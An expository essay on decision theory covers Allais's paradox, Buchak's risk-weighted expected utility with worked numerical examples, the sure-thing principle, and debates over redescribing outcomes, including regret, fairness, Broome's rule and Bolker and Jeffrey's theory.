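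In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 participants to value the options instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of Allais's kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that such valuations can be biased too. They count an effect only if the majority prefers the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other, which random errors of the usual kind shouldn't cause. By this test, 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments show Allais's effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In the 2024 data, each occurs 10 per cent of the time.

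Many people seem to choose as Allais described when the odds and prizes resemble his, but not in general. This matters more for psychology than for the question of how people ought to choose. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between Savage's theory and actual practice may be irrelevant to that question.

### Buchak's risk function

Buchak thinks that people like Bob are rational and that expected-utility theory leaves out something they are entitled to decide for themselves. For a gamble with two outcomes, the theory can be written as the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible gain over it, weighted by the probability p of getting that gain. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the person's *risk function*:

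u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r never falls as p rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Bob's way of valuing coin tosses fits r(p) = p², since r(½) = ¼. His utility is proportional to money, so a toss for £100 or nothing is worth 0 + ¼ × 100 = £25 to him.

With more than two outcomes, he starts from the worst and climbs. He multiplies each step up by r of the chance of getting at least that far. Option D pays at least £1,000 with probability 0.99 and £1,200 with probability 0.19, so its value to him is

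0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = 980.1 + 7.2 = 987.3.

| Option | Expected money | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | £200 | £40 |
| B | £228 | £43.30 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,028 | £987.30 |

Bob therefore prefers B to A and C to D. The difference comes from the blue ball. In the first choice, it raises his chance of winning something from 19 to 20 per cent, which adds only 0.0039 to the weight. In the second, it raises the chance from 99 to 100 per cent, which adds 0.0199, about five times as much. Bob's risk function is convex (it gets steeper as p rises), so each further percentage point adds more weight the closer he is to certainty. The result doesn't depend on his utility being exactly proportional to money. With the same risk function, he would make both choices as long as £1,200 had between about 1.11 and 1.55 times the utility of £1,000, where winning nothing has a utility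 of 0.

With r(p) = p², Bob values a gamble as if he would play it twice and receive the worse result. This is because the chance that two independent plays both reach a certain level is the square of the chance that one does. He isn't pessimistic about the coin, which still passes Ramsey's swap test with him. On Buchak's account, the risk function represents how far he is willing to risk something worse for the chance of something better, which is neither a belief nor a desire.

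A person with a straight utility curve can also refuse small bets without the absurd consequences of Rabin's theorem. Bob won't risk $100 to win $110, but he will risk $1,000 if he can win more than $3,000. He is still quite cautious, since he would refuse to risk $100 to win $299.

Buchak's theory uses older mathematics. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed what economists now call *rank-dependent utility*, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Quiggin took the probabilities as given. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a version that weights events without first assigning them probabilities. Buchak keeps a person's degrees of belief separate from the risk function and proves a representation theorem that recovers both, along with the utilities, from the person's preferences.

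A convex risk function can't fully describe how people choose, because it allows Allais's pattern but not the reverse, which experimenters have found at other odds. Participants in the 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues also tended to prefer a mixture of a sure sum and a lottery to either alone. Bob dislikes such mixtures. He values a coin toss for £100 at exactly £25, but if a second coin decided whether he got the toss or £25, he would value that combined gamble at only £18.75.

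That preference may also be a fault in a theory of rational choice. If two options are equally good, it is hard to see why letting a coin choose between them should be worse. "Rational risk-aversion: Good things come to those who weight" (2024; abstract on PhilPeople) makes this objection to Buchak, although it agrees that expected-utility theory rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk.

Buchak has since applied her approach to other problems. In her forthcoming paper "Taking Risks, With and Without Probabilities", whose abstract is on PhilPeople, she argues that different attitudes to risk are equally good strategies for getting what one wants, and she discusses people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. At a conference in July 2026, she argued that making a risky choice for somebody else is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people (Buchak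 2026).

### The sure-thing principle

Savage's main defence of expected utility on this point is his *sure-thing principle*. If two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect which you prefer. If the ball is red, A and B both pay nothing, and C and D both pay £1,000. So your choice in each pair should depend only on the other twenty balls. The two pairs are identical on those balls, because in each pair one option pays £1,000 on all twenty, and the other pays £1,200 on nineteen and nothing on the last.

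The principle is attractive because only one ball will come out. If it isn't red, a person who wins nothing gets no benefit from the £1,000 that red would have paid, and it is unclear why that possibility should have affected her choice. Buchak answers that she must choose before the draw, when all the results are still possible. The payout on red then affects the gamble as a whole, because it determines whether she can have a guaranteed £1,000. The two sides disagree about whether that guarantee can matter in itself, or only through the results that make it up.

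Savage accepted the sure-thing principle on reflection, but others have been harder to persuade. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky showed 29 people arguments on both sides, and the most common choice afterwards still violated the principle. In "When Choices Are Mistakes" (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for Savage. They asked participants which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83 per cent picked the sure-thing principle. Most of these people then broke it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34 per cent of them changed their choices and 16 per cent gave up the rule.

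*Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) discusses why people choose Allais's way. In a 1968 study, about 40 per cent of participants made these choices, but when they read two prepared arguments, 80 per cent thought Allais's the more logical. In a second experiment with a less numerical presentation, 50 per cent did. The philosopher James Joyce suggested to Buchak that people might choose this way because they treat the £1,000 as already theirs and dread losing it. Joyce and Buchak both consider this irrational. In a small study of health choices, seven participants with Allais's preferences explained both their answers. Two gave reasons like Bob's, two gave reasons like those Joyce described, and three gave a mixture. So at least some people seem to reason as Buchak supposes, but we can't tell from the choices alone who they are.

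### Paying not to know

Someone who violates the principle can lose money when choices come in sequence. Suppose that Bob holds D, and that someone will announce whether the ball is red before showing its colour. He values D at £987.30, so he pays £10 to exchange it for C, which leaves him with a sure £990. If the ball is red, he ends up with £990, whereas D would have paid £1,000. If it isn't red, D now offers a 95 per cent chance of £1,200, which is worth 0.95² × 1,200 = £1,083 to him. So he pays another £10 to change back, and gets whatever D would have paid, minus £20. Either way, he would have had more money if he had kept D.

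*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that arguments like this work only on people who don't look ahead. If Bob foresees that he will change back, he will refuse the first exchange and lose nothing. But foresight can cost him money too. Suppose he holds C and may exchange it for D free of charge after the announcement. He knows that he will do so if the ball isn't red, so the announcement in effect turns C into D and makes him £12.70 worse off by his own valuation. He would pay £10 to prevent the announcement, yet he could have kept both the £10 and the sure £1,000 by listening to it and doing nothing.

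An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to stay ignorant in this way. In a note not published until 1990, Ramsey proved that free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who will use it properly.

Bob can avoid the loss if he decides in advance to keep C and sticks to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended people who choose this way. The policy is reasonable, but it requires Bob to turn down a gamble he now prefers, because of a red ball that he knows won't be drawn.

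It also raises the question of how much a plan should include. If Bob ought to judge whole plans instead of single choices, he should consider all the gambles he expects to face. Independent risks largely even out. One coin toss for $100 is worth $25 to him, but a hundred tosses planned together are worth about $4,720, or $47 each, close to the average payment of $50. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that someone who plans this way will do approximately what expected-utility theory recommends. If Bob instead takes each toss separately, his caution depends on how he happens to divide up his choices, which is hard to regard as a steady attitude to risk.

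### Risks in the rest of life

Even a single choice leaves further risks, because a person who chooses a sure million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money. An expected-utility maximiser can replace these risks with their average utility and get the same answer, but Bob can't. Suppose he has equal chances of ending up with a utility of 0, 1 or 2. His formula gives this gamble a value of 5/9. If he first replaces the two lower results with a single result that he finds as good as an even chance of either, the value becomes 4/9. So he must apply the formula to final outcomes, with all of life's other risks included.

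In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) tested what happens to Allais's choices when Bob's risk function takes these risks into account. They assigned a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning $1 million and 2 to winning $5 million. They assumed that how the rest of life turns out follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Option | Money only | With life's other risks |
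|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.012 | −0.079 |

When only money counts, the sure million beats the gamble below it, as Allais expected. With the other risks included, the gamble is better because the sure million no longer guarantees anything. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million still beats the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, so Buchak's theory now recommends the same choices as expected utility.

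The same is true of the urn example. If Bob's other wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of only £500, D is worth about £19 more to him than C, and B is still worth about £4 more than A.

Other risk functions don't help much. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p and found none that restored Allais's pattern at a standard deviation of 0.2. At 0.1, any power from 2.05 to almost 2.9 restores it. But a person would then have to be sure, to more than twenty decimal places, that she won't lose as much through bad luck as the million is worth.

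Buchak's first reply is that a bell curve is the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely, so life with it will probably be very good, with a small chance of being a good deal worse, while life without it will probably be fairly good, with a small chance of being much better. If the curves are skewed this way, and $5 million has only 1.3 times the utility of $1 million, Bob's risk function gives Allais's pattern at standard deviations of up to 0.17. Buchak admits that nobody really knows how people with Allais's preferences view such sums.

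Her second reply is that people take the example as stated. They treat the million as a good thing they will certainly have, just as people asked whether they would divert a runaway trolley don't look for a third option. If so, their reasoning fits the choice they have in mind, and her theory explains it. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

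The second reply seems better. It doesn't depend on a particular utility curve, and it preserves the example's most interesting point, that someone can care about a guarantee without valuing extra money less as she gets richer. But it also means that we can learn little from Allais's pattern about ordinary bets and investments, where other risks are always present and similar choices recur. Buchak's theory and expected-utility theory are most likely to differ about a single risk that is large compared with everything else in a person's life, such as a dangerous operation.

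## If anything can be a goal, does the theory rule anything out?

Bob's choices fit no utility curve for money, but they can fit expected-utility theory if he also wants something else. Ramsey let people want anything, so Bob may want to avoid risk, or the regret that follows an unlucky gamble. Other people may want fairness or the thrill of betting. But if we may add such things to the outcomes whenever a choice seems to violate the theory, it is hard to see what choice ever could. Even if a man bets his savings on a lame horse, we could say that he wanted above all to make that bet, and so maximised expected utility.

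This complaint is old, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) recall in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* In 1968, Raiffa considered adding regret to Allais's example and objected that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

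### The mother's coin

In some cases the extra want is plainly reasonable. A well-known example comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a fair coin for it.

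Suppose we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat. If a is the utility of Abbie getting it and b is the utility of Ben getting it, the coin toss has an expected utility of ½a + ½b. The average of two numbers can't be greater than both of them, so no values of a and b make the toss her favourite option.

Her preferences fit the theory once the outcomes include how the child came to get the treat. These utilities would do:

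| | Abbie gets the treat | Ben gets the treat |
|---|---|---|
| Their mother gives it outright | 10 | 12 |
| The child wins it in a coin toss | 15 | 17 |

The toss now has an expected utility of 16, compared with 12 for giving the treat to Ben and 10 for giving it to Abbie.

The fuller description also explains why the mother keeps to the result of the toss. Suppose Abbie wins, and Ben asks for another toss because his mother prefers a toss to giving Abbie the treat. If only who got the treat mattered, he would be right, and she ought to toss again every time Abbie won. But she can answer that Abbie has already won a fair toss, and getting the treat that way is a different outcome from getting it because her mother chose her.

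*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces this kind of example back to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, and finds that even a very weak concern for giving people a fair chance conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under that axiom, if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix each with the same third option in the same proportion. The mother thinks giving the treat to Ben is better than giving it to Abbie. If we mix each option equally with giving the treat to Ben, the first mixture gives it to Ben for certain, and the second is the coin toss. So the axiom requires her to think the toss is no better than giving the treat to Ben, but she prefers the toss.

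### Passing up a sure sum

We can redescribe a cautious choice in the same way. A woman may take a sure £100 or enter a draw among the numbers 1 to 100, which pays £105 unless the number is 100. The draw pays £103.95 on average, but she takes the £100. Suppose that each pound is worth one unit of utility to her, except that "nothing, having passed up a sure £100" has utility −500. The draw then has an expected utility of

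0.99 × 105 − 0.01 × 500 = 98.95,

which is less than 100.

Now suppose that nine times in ten the organiser cancels both options and pays nothing, and that she must choose before she knows whether he will. Neither option is now certain, so if she ends up with nothing, she hasn't passed up a sure sum. The £100 has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the draw has 0.099 × 105, or about 10.4, so she takes the draw. Her switch from the £100 to the draw, like the switch in Allais's example with $3,000 and $4,000, fits no utility curve for money alone.

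Someone who makes Allais's choices might dread the frustration of losing, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical person near the end of life who makes them for her children's benefit. The draw will take place after her death, and the children may never hear of it, so nobody will feel frustrated. She may still prefer the safe option, so the textbook adds "incurred avoidable risk" to the outcome itself. That may accurately describe what she wants, but it comes close to repeating that she chose the safe option.

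### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether a child won a treat fairly, so the mother obeys the theory. But it is presumably not rational to care whether a £10 note has an even serial number, so we can't excuse someone's strange choices by adding serial numbers to the outcomes.

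Broome thought that even the rule against circular preferences needs some such limit. Suppose a man prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. If "the sea, when I could have had the mountains" and "the sea, when I could have had the city" are different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. Broome concluded that requiring preferences to be consistent isn't enough, because we must first judge which differences a person may care about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that the standard theory already assumes a decision's description includes everything relevant to the person. The man's preferences are then circular if the sea is the same to him whatever else he could have had.

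James Dreier raised a different objection, which an example from the economist Amartya Sen illustrates. A guest takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, but the small slice when there are only small and medium ones. He seems to have reversed his preference between small and medium, but he may be politely avoiding the largest slice on the plate, which is rational to care about. Another guest might make the same two choices because he is confused, and Broome's rule would excuse him for a reason he doesn't have.

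Baccelli and Mongin find this objection convincing. They think a better rule would distinguish two outcomes only if the actual person prefers one to the other, although this can be hard to find out. They doubt, for example, that it would help to ask someone who has made Allais's choices whether the two chances of getting nothing lead to different outcomes.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects Broome's rule for another reason. Suppose someone would pay 10p to exchange an odd-numbered banknote for an even-numbered one. Under Broome's rule, the two notes count as the same outcome, so she pays 10p for nothing and violates expected-utility theory. Schwarz would say that she does what she should, given her desire, and that only the desire is irrational. This view is closer to that of Ramsey, who never asked whether people's wants were reasonable.

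An exercise in the textbook describes one goal that does cause trouble. A man most wants to avoid maximising expected utility, and his only other desire is to avoid pain. Should he bang his head against the wall? Suppose that failing to maximise expected utility is worth 2 to him and the pain is worth −1. If leaving the wall alone maximised his expected utility, it would be worth 0 and banging his head would be worth 2 − 1 = 1, so banging his head would be better. If banging his head maximised his expected utility, it would be worth −1 and leaving the wall alone would be worth 2, so leaving the wall alone would be better. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so he can't use the rule of maximising expected utility to decide.

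### A fixed list of goods

Economists usually restrict the theory further by assuming that utility depends only on material goods, so an outcome is a list of who owns what. If they also assume that these goods have diminishing marginal utility, they can derive regularities such as the law of demand (people buy less of a good when its price rises). This version makes definite predictions, and some of them are wrong. For example, it implies that no rational mother would prefer tossing a coin to choosing which of her children gets a treat.

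The usual remedy is to add a term to the theory for something like regret or risk, alongside the utility of goods. According to the textbook, this doesn't generalise well, since people also care about many other things, such as fairness and politeness. Schwarz thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what consumers buy, while philosophers want a general account of how goals and beliefs bear on choice, and the two groups use "utility" for different things. That explains much of the disagreement, but it leaves open whether the philosophers' version can be tested.

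### Testing a goal by other choices

The textbook's answer is that many respectable scientific theories make no predictions by themselves, so researchers test them together with other assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players at the world chess championship want to win and can see the board. If a player gave away her queen for nothing, we would have evidence that she had not maximised expected utility.

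We can test the mother's goal in a similar way. If she wants fairness, she should refuse a coin she knows has two heads, even if the children would never find out. If she merely enjoys tossing coins, she should be equally happy to toss one to decide which saucepan to use. The first choice suggests a goal, and later choices can show that we guessed wrong.

Buchak rejects redescription as a defence of expected utility. One of her warnings is that a theorist who misstates a person's reasons may explain one choice but will then attribute to that person other preferences she doesn't have. Suppose we explain Bob's caution by his dread of ending up with nothing after passing up a sure sum. This implies that when there is no sure sum to pass up, he would go by average money, since an extra pound is always worth the same to him. He would then prefer a coin toss for £100 or nothing, worth £50 on average,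 to one for £60 or £20, worth £40. But Bob values a toss by adding only a quarter of the difference between the prizes to the smaller prize, so he values the first at £25 and the second at £30, and chooses the second.

We could then say that Bob dreads passing up a *safer gamble*. But if we invent a new dread after every failed prediction, it is fair to call the theory empty.

### Regret worked out in full

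Baccelli and Mongin complain that people who redescribe outcomes usually add regret only where they need it. The woman who took the sure £100 may also regret her choice, since she would probably have won £105 in the draw. If her regret is the difference between what she got and what the other option would have paid, it works out as follows:

| Her choice | Regret if the number is 1 to 99 | Regret if the number is 100 |
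|---|---|---|
| Sure £100 | £5 | £0 |
| Draw | £0 | £100 |

If the organiser may cancel the offer, these regrets stay the same when the offer goes ahead, and there is nothing to regret when he cancels it. Someone who wants to keep her greatest possible regret small should therefore take the £100 whether or not he may cancel. So this kind of regret can't explain why the woman switched.

Disappointment works better, if we measure it as how far a result falls short of the chosen option's average payout. Getting nothing from the draw is about £104 short of the average in the first case but only about £10 short in the second, which can explain the switch. But the value of getting nothing now depends on what she would have won with other numbers, and Savage's sure-thing principle was meant to exclude that dependence. Writing the disappointment into the outcomes saves the principle only trivially,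 because the two choices no longer have the relevant outcomes in common and so the principle doesn't apply to them.

Baccelli and Mongin think redescription works best for people who dislike unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but he would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities for the three colours fit both preferences.

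We can instead treat what the urn contains and which ball comes out as separate questions. A bet on red has a ⅓ chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black has a chance of 0, ⅓ or ⅔. Suppose a person values these chances along a concave curve, as cautious people value money. She will then prefer to bet on red if she has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow. Similarly, she will prefer "black or yellow", which has a ⅔ chance whatever the urn contains, to "red or yellow", which has a chance of ⅓, ⅔ or 1. But this solution changes the rule as well as the description, since expected utility requires the curve to be straight.

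Schwarz denies that his approach is arbitrary, because for every option he would include in the outcome everything that would be true if the person chose it. He sees no reason to treat descriptions in terms of money alone as the default. Ramsey's "courses of the world" are outcomes of this kind. Including everything answers the complaint that philosophers make up outcomes to suit each example. But Baccelli and Mongin are right that a person can't use the sure-thing principle to decide whether to care about risk, because she must decide that before she can describe her outcomes.

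### Impossible gambles

Detailed outcomes also make utility harder to measure. To find the mother's utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, an observer would ask her to compare some outcome with a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat outright" and "Ben gets the treat outright". But if a lottery decides who gets the treat, neither child gets it outright, so she is being asked to rank an option that couldn't exist. Similarly, no gamble can have "£100, without having taken any risk" as one of its prizes.

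Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require preferences among all such lotteries. If we leave out the impossible ones, their theorem no longer proves that the mother has a utility function whose average she maximises. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this a real drawback, because we lose both a popular way to define utility and a popular argument for the rule.

Savage's theory has the same problem. He required preferences among every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, which Broome calls the *rectangular field assumption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. She likes lemonade better in hot weather, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But one of Savage's options must then give her that outcome when the weather is cold.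 If we leave the weather out of the outcome, its value will vary with the weather, which another of his axioms forbids. Dreier has argued that these nonsensical options don't matter much, but it is hard to see what it would mean to prefer one of them to another.

Ramsey's gambles may avoid the contradiction, depending on what we take them to be. If a gamble is something the mother could choose to do, she runs into the same contradiction. But a gamble can also be a conditional statement that she would like to be true. For example, if a coin that somebody tossed long ago landed heads, she gives Abbie the treat outright, and if it landed tails, she gives it to Ben outright. She doesn't know how the coin landed and doesn't use it to decide, so this possibility is strange but not contradictory.

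Bradley adds that his reconstruction of Ramsey doesn't need every outcome to be possible in every circumstance. But the mother can't bring such possibilities about, so the observer has to ask her which she would prefer, as with the official's imaginary gambles on the election.

### Bolker and Jeffrey's alternative

In the 1960s Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't need gambles. They measured how much a person would like a proposition to be true, and used "a or b" in place of a lottery between a and b. If a and b can't both be true, the rule is

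u(a or b) = [P(a)u(a) + P(b)u(b)] / [P(a) + P(b)],

where P is the person's degree of belief.

Suppose the children's grandmother is looking after them. Their mother believes to degree 0.3 that she will give the treat to Abbie outright, to degree 0.1 that she will give it to Ben outright, and to degree 0.6 that she will toss a coin. With the utilities given earlier, "she gives it to one of them outright" has a utility of (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 12)/0.4 = 10.5, while "she tosses a coin" has a utility of 16. The mother can compare these without imagining a contradictory lottery in which the treat is given without a lottery, because "a or b" is possible whenever a or b is.

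Two of their axioms replace most of what Savage had required. Under *averaging*, "a or b" can't be better than both a and b, or worse than both. *Impartiality* provides a test for whether two equally good propositions are also equally probable. Suppose p and q are equally good and r is better than either. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally probable, so replacing r with any other proposition should give the same result. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

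The main drawback is that a person's preferences may not determine her beliefs. Suppose a voter believes to degree 0.5 that her party will win, and a win has utility 1 for her and a loss −1. For each proposition she has a view about, we can multiply its probability by 1 plus half its utility, and divide its utility by the same number. Her degree of belief in a win becomes 0.75, and the utilities of a win and a loss become ⅔ and −2. All her preferences stay the same, so we can't tell from them whether she thinks a win is more likely than a loss or equally likely.

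This works only if every proposition originally had a utility above −2. If some utilities are lower but there is still a floor, we can use a smaller fraction than half, and if utility has a ceiling, we can adjust the numbers in the opposite direction. So the theory gives unique beliefs only for someone whose utility has neither a floor nor a ceiling. The ceiling that protects a person from Menger's game and the devil's trades would make her beliefs harder to measure.

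Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, also object that Bolker and Jeffrey's theory blurs the distinction between acts, states and consequences and doesn't allow events with zero probability. James Joyce restored unique beliefs by adding the person's own judgements about which propositions are more probable. This seems sensible, but it gives up Ramsey's aim of deriving degrees of belief from preferences alone. Bradley obtained a similar result by adding conditional statements to Jeffrey's propositions, which brings the theory closer to Ramsey's.

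### Fixing the goal first

The theory rules out a good deal if we settle what a person wants before we look at the choice we hope to predict. If we assume that the cautious woman cares only about how much money she ends up with, she must make the same choice whether or not the organiser may cancel the offer, whatever the shape of her utility curve. If she takes the £100 in one case and the draw in the other, either our assumption is wrong or she isn't maximising expected utility.

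If we assume instead that "nothing, having passed up a sure £100" has utility −500 for her, we get different predictions. She should turn down the draw when the chance of getting nothing is 1 in 100, but accept it when the chance is 1 in 200, since its expected utility is about 102. At 1 in 121, she should be indifferent. If she still refuses at 1 in 200, we may have underestimated her dread. We can then choose a lower number, but it must fit both her earlier and later choices.

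The same applies to the candidate who cares only about office. She must take whichever option gives her the best chance of it, even if she loses money or honour by it. If she refuses to forge ballots, although she believes this would raise her chance of office from 0.4 to 0.9, office can't be all she wants. We could have found this out earlier by asking whether she would rather win by fraud or lose honestly. If she would rather lose honestly, and minds the fraud just as much when it fails, we can predict that she will refuse to forge ballots even if doing so would guarantee her the win.

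Claims that everybody seeks power need the same care. If a hermit refuses to become abbot, someone who believes such a claim could say that the hermit is seeking power over his own time. But the believer could also have said that the hermit was seeking power if he had accepted the post, so the claim doesn't help us predict what the hermit will do. If "power" means authority over other people, the claim does imply a prediction, but the wrong one, that the hermit will accept.
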